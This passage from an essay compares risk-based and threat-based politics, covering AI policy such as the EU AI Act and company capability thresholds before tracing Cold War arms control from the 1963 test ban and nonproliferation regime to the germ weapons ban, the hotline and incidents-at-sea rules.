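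The other objection is that risk politics never ends. People notice emergency measures and can demand their repeal, whereas routine assessments and risk categories draw less scrutiny. They can slowly change what people regard as normal, until they amount to a milder but permanent state of emergency. Officials may also come to see the groups they classify as "at risk" as dangers themselves. One objection is that risk politics does too little and the other is that it controls too much, but both can be true of the same policy. Britain, for example, could monitor its vulnerability to floods in ever more detail while losing interest in emissions.

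### Risk and threat in AI policy

Most existing AI regulation is risk politics in Corry's sense. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It bans a few, such as social scoring. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Chatbot providers mainly have to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, and most other software faces few requirements or none. The law does not single out a foreign enemy, and it exempts systems built solely for military or national security purposes, the usual subjects of threat politics.

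Company safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the AI company Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and required stronger safeguards at each higher level of ability. It also committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind. This fits Corry's description of risk because the company responds to an ability that makes harm possible before anyone has tried to misuse the model.

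The best-known warning about AI is harder to classify. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Although the statement uses the word "risk", Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat-based because it presents AI as an existential danger and puts it beside dangers that have justified exceptional measures before. They class a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, as risk-based, although it also mentions existential risks to humanity. The two differ in their remedies. The scientists in the dialogues asked for research and an international governance regime, while the 2023 statement proposes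 no measures. Calling the 2023 statement threat-based therefore takes some guesswork. Governments prepare for pandemics largely through standing public health programmes and for nuclear war largely through armies, and the signatories did not indicate which model they had in mind.

The classification comes from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's study of twenty-five texts, which appeared in a Colombian journal but concerns the United States. The first section described how these texts paired dangers with remedies. The researchers searched government websites for documents that explicitly linked AI with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, and added statements by technical organisations and independent experts and articles from CNN and the *New York Times*. They labelled passages with thirty codes, drawn first from the theory and then extended after an initial reading. They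 counted urgency and explicit threat language as signs of threat logic, and mentions of underlying causes, everyday dangers and conventional regulation as signs of risk logic.

They found both logics inside the American government. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation made up 20.3% of all codings and militarization 1.6%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation made up 3.3% and militarization 10.7%. They think the difference comes mainly from the institutions, because defence and security bodies look for adversaries while civilian departments manage problems. The party in power might also matter, as most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term, but the researchers had too few texts to settle this. Two of the twenty-five texts fitted neither logic and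 read as ordinary politics.

Their counts also bear on Corry's argument. About six of every hundred passages coded "risk" were also coded for regulation, against about two of every hundred coded "threat". Militarization appeared with both words at nearly the same rate, between two and three per hundred, but with "adversary" at about seven per hundred. The higher rate for "adversary" suggests that a speaker can call AI a grave threat without inviting a military response, provided the threat is the technology itself.

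The study has limits besides its size. Because it searched for documents about security, it cannot show how often officials discuss AI without mentioning security. The corpus ends in 2024, before Trump returned to office. The article does not report testing whether a second reader would have coded the passages the same way. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend the risk approach as more sustainable and friendlier to international cooperation, with AI eventually becoming part of ordinary politics. They may be right, but counting how often officials use certain wording cannot test whether the risk approach has these advantages.

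### A danger that may give no warning

A catastrophe caused by AI would be uncertain and perhaps distant, which favours treating it as a risk. Precautions against a risk make sense even if nobody intends the harm, and governments can start on them before there is an emergency. Governments usually treat a danger as a threat only after an event. American leaders did so after the attacks of September 2001, and even in Britain it took floods to move climate change up the security agenda, but with AI the event itself could be irreversible.

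Risk politics assumes that people can survive their mistakes and adjust. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. Von Lucke and colleagues note that people can typically insure against risks but not against security threats, because those end in destruction. Extinction is a threat by that test, even if its causes look like those of a risk. A sudden danger would also leave regulators little time to tighten rules gradually, as they are used to doing.

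One option is to handle the slow work through risk politics but agree on emergency measures in advance, so that a particular test result stops development without a new argument about whether the situation is grave enough. A capability threshold that triggers a pause is a small version of this. It works only if tests reveal the dangerous ability before it does harm. It also makes the question of who finds a risk tolerable more pressing, because a company that sets its own threshold is choosing a level of danger for people who have no say in it.

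Rival governments might find it easier to cooperate on a danger treated as a risk, because neither has to accept the role of the enemy. Precaution still burdens the country that takes it. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty, covered only about 15% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in its second period, and talks on a wider agreement that would include the United States and China were still failing in 2013. An AI threshold that bound only one country's companies would similarly leave companies elsewhere uncovered.

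## How did security arguments help win the test ban, nonproliferation controls and the germ weapons ban?

Three Cold War agreements bound the leading rivals of their day, unlike the Kyoto targets, which never bound the United States or China. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Under the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, most states eventually promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 outlawed germ weapons. Leaders publicly defended all three as protection for humanity, but the officials and senators who had to approve them mostly wanted to know whether restraint would leave their own country weaker.

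### The test ban

The three nuclear powers began negotiating over nuclear tests in October 1958 and stopped testing while they talked. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed. President John F. Kennedy tried again to reach an agreement with a speech in Washington on 10 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

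In his *American University Commencement Address*, Kennedy (1963) said the two strongest countries were also the two in most danger, because each would be the other's main target and a war would destroy within 24 hours everything they had built. He said the poisons from a nuclear exchange would reach the far corners of the globe and people not yet born. He also asked Americans to examine their own attitudes instead of waiting for Soviet leaders to improve theirs. In this part of the speech, he treated war itself and the cycle of weapons and counter-weapons as the threat, and he wanted to protect people on both sides.

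He argued more narrowly for the test ban, saying it would check the arms race and the further spread of nuclear arms and "increase our security". He added that even hostile nations would keep treaties that served their own interests, and only those. He could therefore appeal to common humanity without asking either government to make a sacrifice.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called the speech the best by any American president since Roosevelt, and negotiators agreed on a text within seven weeks, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr and Montford 2003). Khrushchev also had his own reasons to want a treaty. Soviet officials were worried that West Germany would get the bomb, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as a country that refused to cooperate.

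The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, were harder to persuade, and their opposition in Senate hearings would have killed the treaty. In April 1963 they argued that the United States could stay ahead in nuclear weapons only by testing energetically "in all environments". Supporters replied that a ban would protect the American lead. A panel chaired by the physicist Hans Bethe had made this case in March 1958. It expected the United States to be ahead in nearly all weight classes by the end of the year, and argued that the Soviet Union would find it hard to catch up if both sides then stopped testing. Bethe said privately that autumn that the United States already had weapons of "every type in every yield". By 1963 the argument had become common. In a Senate debate preserved in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty -Understandings* (1963), a supporter of the treaty said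 that every witness except Edward Teller, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, believed the United States was ahead and thought the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks.

Kennedy also argued that a ban would slow the spread of the bomb. In March 1963 he said that by the 1970s there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers, which he called "the greatest possible danger and hazard". Countries seeking the bomb would want to test it, and a treaty would increase the pressure on them not to. Kennedy's main worry was China. His advisers hoped that a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union would restrain Beijing, and they considered joint military action with Moscow against the Chinese programme if it did not. When Harriman raised the subject, Khrushchev replied that China would be "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons. Some advisers also knew that a country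 could develop a bomb by testing underground. Kennedy conceded that the treaty could not wholly prevent the spread of nuclear arms but called it "an important opening wedge". China refused to sign and exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty on four conditions, known as the safeguards. A Defense Department letter of August 1963, reprinted in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), set them out:

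- an aggressive and continuing programme of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere at short notice;
- better detection of violations and of Soviet and Chinese progress.

The letter promised that underground tests would serve as many as possible of the aims of unrestricted testing. If the treaty collapsed, the armed forces were to be ready to test existing weapons in the atmosphere within about two months, and new designs within about three. In his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Kennedy had told the public that both sides could destroy the human race several times over. A month later, his officials promised senators the "highest practicable rate of progress" in nuclear technology.

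To keep these promises, the Atomic Energy Commission asked in October for $94.6 million more for weapons work that year and almost $18 million for twelve building projects, including a cafeteria extension at Livermore. Congressman Craig Hosmer thought the safeguards would need about $1 billion in capital spending and $250 million a year after that. The Senate had already approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after years of public protest over fallout.

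### Testing moves underground

Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958, or about 38 a year. None of the three tested in the atmosphere after the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* lists 928 tests at the Nevada site, only 100 of them atmospheric. According to the United Nations, three quarters of all Cold War test explosions were underground. France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

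An essay a few years later in The New York Review of Books called the treaty "a bonanza for the military", complaining that total testing had risen and that engineers had perfected missile defences and missiles with several separately aimed warheads through underground tests. Whether testing rose depends on the starting point. The Russian news agency TASS gives 178 explosions for 1962, during the rush after the moratorium collapsed, and an average of about 55 a year from 1955 to 1989. No later year came close to the 1962 total. But tests were more frequent on average after the treaty than in the mid-1950s, so the treaty stopped the contamination while weapons development continued.

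Kennedy had wanted a ban on all tests, but security thinking on both sides helped prevent one. Seismic instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. They first asked for 20 inspections a year, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would offer only two or three. Both governments saw inspection as a form of spying. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered Soviet weakness, and President Eisenhower had wanted inspections partly to open up Soviet society.

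Secrecy worsened the dispute over inspections. After a series of underground tests in 1958, a US Air Force office reported that earthquakes would be much harder to distinguish from explosions than experts had thought. The office had badly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists rightly disputed the figures, but the analysis was so highly classified that the Americans took several years to discover the mistake. By then it had helped harden the American demand for inspections. In this case one extraordinary measure, secrecy, hindered another, the test ban.

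### Keeping the bomb from other countries

In August 1962 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told the Soviet ambassador that their governments disagreed about which countries would be most dangerous with nuclear weapons, but that both would be better off if none of those countries got them. The Nonproliferation Treaty turned this shared preference into law. It recognised as nuclear powers only the five states that had exploded a device before 1967. All other members had to agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. The five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but set no deadline.

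A common account, summarised in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum, No. 8* (2015), treats the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as a grand bargain in which most states gave up the bomb in return for disarmament and help with peaceful nuclear energy. A rival account describes it as a cartel through which the nuclear powers kept a valuable weapon to themselves. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the two. In its model, some states want the bomb whatever others do, so the superpowers have to coerce them. The superpowers can coerce a few states only if most of the others comply voluntarily, and those others comply because they expect the superpowers to stop their neighbours from getting the bomb. The superpowers need to act together, partly to share the burden and partly so that neither can exploit the other's efforts. If Washington had pressed an ally alone,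 for example, Moscow could have courted that ally.

Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' interest in this arrangement to trouble with their allies. France became more defiant within NATO, China quarrelled with the Soviet Union, and an ally with its own bomb depended less on its protector. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, similarly argues that since 1945 the United States has tried to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons to friends and enemies alike, to protect itself from attack and keep its freedom of action. He adds, in a passage quoted by Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, that global security may be a welcome by-product of this effort but is not its motive.

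On this reading, each superpower wanted to protect itself and its position among its allies, and the threat they shared was anyone else getting the bomb, not the weapons they already had. The world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers in the same forum, thinks this account gives allies too much importance. In the 1950s the United States had shared some nuclear weapons with NATO, and a congressional committee found American control over weapons at some European bases dangerously weak. Nuti argues that the policy changed because the Soviet Union became able to strike American cities, which made a war started by another country's bomb far more dangerous to the United States. He also thinks that West Germany worried Moscow much more than China did. If he is right, Kennedy's theme of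 shared vulnerability helped to produce the treaty by persuading the superpowers to keep nuclear weapons in fewer hands, but it left them free to build more.

Export controls extended the arrangement to equipment and materials. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The following year seven exporting countries, including both superpowers, met in London, and they later agreed to sell a list of nuclear items only to buyers that accepted inspection. France took part although it had not joined the treaty. Importers bore most of the burden. India had refused to sign the treaty because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else. In War on the Rocks, Gavin describes how Washington combined such controls with sanctions, threats of force and security guarantees, so that some countries lost access to technology while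 others gained US protection.

The United States did not apply the pressure evenly. In her review for the forum, Julia Macdonald accepts that it pressed Israel, South Africa and Pakistan harder than many scholars had thought, but suspects that it would have gone further if they had been less useful. Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

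Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread, contrary to earlier studies. Kennedy's figure is a weak baseline because he was warning the public, not making a careful forecast. Counting nuclear-armed countries also misses those that stop just short of building a bomb. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, notes that scholars now describe a spectrum that includes "threshold" and hedging states. Even so, West Germany, for one, would very likely have acquired a bomb if both superpowers had been indifferent.

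### Iraq

Gavin includes preventive military action among the tools of American nonproliferation policy. The most costly use of it was the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. President George W. Bush's administration argued that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, was seeking nuclear ones and might pass such weapons to terrorists. It proposed to protect Americans and their allies from a particular government. The United States had thousands of nuclear warheads itself, so the argument depended entirely on who owned the weapons, which made removing the owner look like a remedy.

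Inspections already offered a way to control the technology itself. Inspectors had dismantled most of Iraq's weapons programmes in the 1990s, and they returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

The American Congress had authorised force the previous October, and the British Parliament also supported it, but the Security Council did not. The United States and Britain withdrew a resolution that lacked the votes and invaded Iraq on 20 March. American investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

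Bush and his advisers also hoped to remake the region's politics, so nonproliferation was not the only reason for the war. But the argument about weapons of mass destruction won the votes. Macdonald asked how the nonproliferation regime would work if one superpower had to enforce it without the other. In Iraq, Washington acted against the objections of Russia, China and France, and bore most of the cost. Other governments drew different lessons. Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its weapons programmes. North Korea, which had announced that January that it was leaving the Nonproliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and was not invaded.

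### The germ weapons ban

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. He said the United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He warned that such weapons could have uncontrollable consequences, cause global epidemics and harm future generations. This warning used the language of humanity securitization, which presents the technology itself as the threat.

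American germ weapons could not have started a global plague because their agents did not spread from person to person, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a history by Ed Regis. Regis suggested that Nixon renounced the weapons in response to the controversy over a 1968 test in Utah that went wrong and killed 3,000 sheep. The review questions this explanation because the test involved nerve gas, a chemical weapon. It says the more likely reason was that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale, and a poor country could use them to offset American nuclear power.

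Supporters of renunciation also argued that biological weapons had little military value. A weapon can be very destructive, as the trials suggested, and still be of little use to a particular army. Infections take days to develop and the weather affects where the germs go, so a commander cannot plan an attack that depends on them. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that the country would never use germs, and would respond to an enemy who did with a nuclear strike. He therefore gave up little by renouncing the weapons, and if renunciation discouraged other countries, it would protect an American advantage. The weapons had few powerful defenders at home, and Nixon did not have to offer them concessions on the scale of the 1963 safeguards.

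Nixon treated chemical weapons differently. In the same announcement he renounced the first use of lethal chemical weapons but kept the stockpile, which the armed forces valued as a deterrent. In 1968 Britain had proposed dealing with biological weapons separately. The Soviet Union wanted to ban both kinds together until March 1971, when it accepted a separate ban on biological weapons. That convention opened for signature in April 1972. Governments did not agree to ban chemical weapons until 1993.

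The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, an arrangement Baruch had refused to accept for atomic energy in 1946. This was easier to tolerate because the weapons had low military value, so cheating seemed to offer little.

The Soviet leadership evidently disagreed. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes posing as civilian research centres, and the secret programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior official in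 the programme who defected that year, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans had hidden their work more deeply. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to convince them otherwise. The convention failed to stop Soviet work on germs that could cause a global epidemic, a risk that the programme Nixon ended had not posed.

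Nathan Sears nevertheless counted the convention as a success, because the great powers had agreed that the weapons endangered everyone. His theory offers reasons they could agree. By 1972 the nuclear balance was fairly stable, and giving up germ weapons did not threaten it. No strong domestic group fought for the weapons, and Nixon did not think he needed them. Haydn Belfield objects that Soviet cheating after 1972 makes the success doubtful. The decision to give up the weapons is also a problem for Sears, whose theory is about whether the nation's safety or humanity's prevails when the two conflict. For Nixon they did not conflict, so his decision cannot show that concern for humanity outweighed fear of a rival. That concern plainly did not outweigh fear of a rival in the Soviet Union.

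### The price of restraint

Governments negotiated each of these agreements alongside a broader measure that failed or came much later. They banned tests in the atmosphere but not underground, and germ weapons two decades before nerve gas. They restricted the spread of nuclear weapons while building thousands more. The broader measures would all have taken away something the armed forces valued. The danger to humanity does not explain why governments chose the narrower ones, since the superpowers' own arsenals were a greater threat than an Indian or West German bomb.

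Verification is another possible explanation, since other countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance but could not reliably detect small underground ones. But the United States refused a complete test ban because the Soviet Union offered too few inspections, then later signed the germ weapons ban with none. It seems to have demanded more proof of compliance when what it was giving up had more military value.

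The ban required little military sacrifice, but that does not explain its timing. In 1959, 1961 and 1962, the United States had suggested a ban limited to the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until late spring 1963. By then the military terms had hardly changed, but the Cuban crisis had frightened both leaders, the Soviet quarrel with China had worsened, and Kennedy had spoken publicly of the Soviet Union as a country with the same interest in survival. These influences are hard to separate, but the speech probably made it easier for Khrushchev to accept terms he had already seen.

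Governments do not always recognise when a ban would be to their advantage. The Joint Chiefs and Bethe both thought the United States was ahead, but they disagreed about whether a ban would preserve that lead or waste it. Kennedy's officials had to win that argument before a ban could look like a small sacrifice. They did so partly by promising safeguards to make up for what the partial ban took away. The safeguards funded work on new weapons at the laboratories and the means to resume atmospheric tests.

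A complete ban came only after the Cold War, when the five recognised nuclear powers signed a treaty against all nuclear explosions in 1996. By then the United States had conducted 1,030 tests and China 45, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The United States again had the most to gain from a freeze, but the Senate refused to ratify the treaty, and China has not ratified it either. Governments have mostly observed the ban anyway. In January 2026 the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* reported the longest period without a nuclear explosion since 1945, while the Trump administration was arguing for a return to testing.

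## Why did the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate against accidental war?

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 persuaded the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate against accidental war. From 1963 they made agreements that dealt only with the risk of a war starting by mistake. The test ban and the germ weapons ban each required governments to give something up, however little, but these agreements left every weapon in place.

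During the crisis the two leaders exchanged letters that embassy staff had to translate, encode and cable. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October reached the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. local time. A note on the State Department's text, reprinted as *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), shows that officials passed it to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, more than eleven hours later. The next morning Radio Moscow broadcast a second, tougher letter demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers could not tell whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or lost control of his government, and Kennedy decided to answer the first letter. On 28 October Khrushchev announced over the radio that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy replied at once, "even though the official text has not yet reached me" (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President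 Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962).

Khrushchev had written to Kennedy on 26 October 1962 that if war broke out "it would not be in our power to stop it". He compared the two governments to people pulling on the ends of a knotted rope until nobody could untie it. The letter is poor evidence of his candour, because he was trying to escape a crisis that his own missiles had caused and still insisted that they were defensive. But his argument did not depend on trust. He said that only lunatics or suicides would attack, knowing that the other side would retaliate. If neither leader was a lunatic or suicidal, the remaining danger was a war that neither had chosen.

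### The hotline

The idea of a direct line predated the Cuban missile crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, proposed one to American officials in 1958, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). In July 1962 the Soviet Union asked for better communications between heads of government, but only as part of a plan for general and complete disarmament, as FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* explains. After the crisis, the United States offered a list of measures against accidental war that the two sides could adopt separately, and Moscow accepted the line as a separate measure. Representatives of the two countries signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, ten days after the American University speech. Kennedy called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

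The hotline linked teleprinters, not red telephones, in Washington and Moscow. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side typed in its own language and the other side translated. The planners preferred writing because a leader on the telephone might speak in anger, or an interpreter might make a mistake. FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), the text of the agreement, required each government to keep its end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader.

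Operators enciphered the messages on machines from the Norwegian company STK, according to Crypto Museum. The machines used one-time tapes, strips of random characters that sender and receiver each used only once. The method is public knowledge, and nobody can break it if the operators follow the rules, so the two governments could write to each other in secret without revealing how their own ciphers worked.

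### Six days in June 1967

For almost four years the operators sent only test messages. The first real message arrived at 7:59 on the morning of 5 June 1967, Washington time, a few hours after Israel had attacked Egypt. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, asked President Lyndon Johnson to use his influence with Israel to stop the fighting. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the two sides exchanged twenty messages before the war ended on 10 June. According to the log attached to *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (Johnson, 1967), Johnson approved his answer at 8:47, his operators sent it at 8:57, and Moscow received it at 8:59.

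This speed was most useful on 8 June, when Israeli aircraft and boats attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast. American carriers sent planes towards the ship, and Soviet officers could have mistaken them for a strike on Egypt. Johnson used the line to explain that the planes were going to investigate, according to documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. Kosygin, who first learned of the attack from this message, passed the explanation on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

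Two days earlier, Johnson had complained about Soviet reports that American planes were fighting alongside Israel. Moscow checked with its naval crews in the Mediterranean, who had seen no sign of this, and the Soviet media stopped making the accusation. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the crews had reported, and American diplomats kept rebutting a charge that Moscow had dropped.

Simon and Simon doubt that the hotline achieved much. Moscow had helped to start the crisis by giving Egypt false intelligence about Israeli troops, but neither leader used the line in the three weeks before the war. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials drafted Kosygin's first message before the fighting, to gain time for the Arab armies. On 10 June, as Israeli forces advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the line to threaten Soviet action, "including military". Johnson made no threat in reply and assured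 him that Israel was about to stop. Meanwhile, Johnson's advisers moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, expecting Soviet ships to notice. Simon and Simon give most of the credit for the outcome to the calm American replies.

They also found that a fast channel could get ahead of slower ones. On the same day, a KGB officer invited an American official to lunch to find out how Washington would react if the Soviet Union intervened, but the leaders had already exchanged their messages. If that exchange had gone badly, information from the lunch that might have calmed Soviet leaders would have come too late.

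### Rules for accidents, ships and missile tests

The hotline let leaders talk but did not oblige them to. The two governments added obligations in the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which they signed on 30 September 1971. Each side promised:

- to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons;
- to tell the other immediately about any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a weapon and risk war, and to try to make the weapon harmless;
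- to tell the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that might risk war;
- to give advance notice of missile tests that would fly beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

Negotiators worked out the agreement on accidental war during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which were mainly about the number of missiles. The two governments signed it eight months before the first limits on missiles. That same day, they also agreed to add satellite circuits to the hotline.

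Accidents at sea were a more common problem. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes pretended to attack. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, scraped against two Soviet destroyers on successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier in the Norwegian Sea and then crashed, killing the bomber's crew. John Warner, the secretary of the US Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

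The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required ships to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal their intentions, and not to aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships. Ships following another vessel had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. The Soviet side wanted fixed distances, but the Americans refused, so the agreement left the distances to captains' judgement. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to review incidents. These meetings kept complaints among naval officers, who had a professional interest in not losing ships.

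Warner later became a senator, and in the 1980s he and Senator Sam Nunn proposed centres where American and Soviet officers would work side by side to prevent a crisis from becoming a nuclear war. The Reagan administration wanted something more modest, and under the agreement of September 1987 each government opened its own Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the defence ministry. Staff exchanged routine notices over a dedicated satellite link, at first about the missile tests covered by earlier agreements, and later passed on data under arms control treaties, while leaders kept the hotline for emergencies.

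### Sharing the idea of a lock

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters a code held by higher authority. American laboratories developed such locks in response to alarm in Congress over the bombs at European bases. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the armed forces to fit them to weapons in Europe. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the principle in a public speech, knowing that Soviet officials would read it. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to copy the idea but kept the engineering secret.

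In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that whether governments share safety technology with a rival depends on the kind of technology as well as their interest in the rival's safety. An official can explain a simple coded lock in a speech, and the rival's engineers can then design their own. More advanced systems are part of the warhead's design, so helping a rival with them may reveal secrets about one's own weapons. These systems also depend on know-how that engineers learn by working together. Governments allow that kind of help only when the specialists on both sides already have working relationships and some trust.

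American and Russian weapons scientists developed relationships with each other in the 1990s. Contacts with China were more limited and more recent. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that they followed the political opening of the early 1970s, and that China was a latecomer eager to learn. In the 1990s, China showed interest in advanced locks for nuclear weapons, but Washington turned it down. In 1999, a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs, and the contacts between weapons laboratories ended.

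Nobody can say how much difference McNaughton's speech made. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep control of their weapons, and for years they stored warheads apart from their missiles and bombers. The United States also did not always use its locks as intended. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that until 1977 the Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has disputed this.

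RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the precedent to AI. It suggests that the United States may again want its competitors to be safer out of self-interest, but that risk management procedures and incident reporting are the less risky subjects for cooperation. This is because a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

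### Why enemies could agree

Neither government could gain from an accidental war. A state that secretly breaks a limit on missiles may get ahead of its rival, but a state that hides an accidental launch risks retaliation. Reporting an accident protects the government that reports it, even if the other government has never been honest. The agreements on accidents could therefore work without inspectors, whereas disagreement over the number of inspections had blocked a complete test ban.

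The measures also revealed little and took no weapons away from the armed forces, so winning their consent did not require anything like the safeguards of 1963. The agreements' omissions suggest that these conditions mattered. The 1972 rules did not cover submerged submarines, which are safe only while their location is secret. American officials were wary of jointly staffed centres partly because shared work in a crisis might expose intelligence sources.

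As Lewis-Jones hoped, each government contributed to wider safety by protecting its own country, while still regarding the other as the enemy. Accidental war threatened both countries, but it was not an opponent that either had to deter or defeat. Most of the measures were also risk politics in Corry's sense, since a routine notice of a missile test is more like a building code than an emergency power. Even so, the two governments separated these measures from disarmament, which they had discussed for years without result, only after a crisis frightened them.

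### Did the measures change anything?

The naval agreement has the best record. Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), found that serious incidents became less frequent after 1972, even though the Soviet navy was growing and meeting American ships more often. The navies also kept holding their annual meetings after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when most other military contacts stopped. But the rules could prevent only unwanted collisions. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

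The crisis channels have a weaker record. FAS notes that the two sides used the hotline again in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. During the war, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that he might send troops to Egypt, and the United States put its forces on worldwide alert. In December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to demand that the Soviet Union withdraw from Afghanistan, and Brezhnev refused. Neither dispute was a misunderstanding, so better communication could not settle it.

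The false alarms are a harder test, because the 1971 agreement was written to deal with them. In November 1979 a training exercise caused American warning computers to display a massive Soviet attack. Brezhnev complained to Carter after newspapers reported it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the outside world learned of it only after the Cold War. A country's own computer errors arguably fall outside the agreement, but both governments kept quiet about events that frightened their own officers, probably because admitting them would have been embarrassing and might have revealed weaknesses in their warning systems. Admitting a mistaken launch may protect a government, but a government can keep a false alarm secret.

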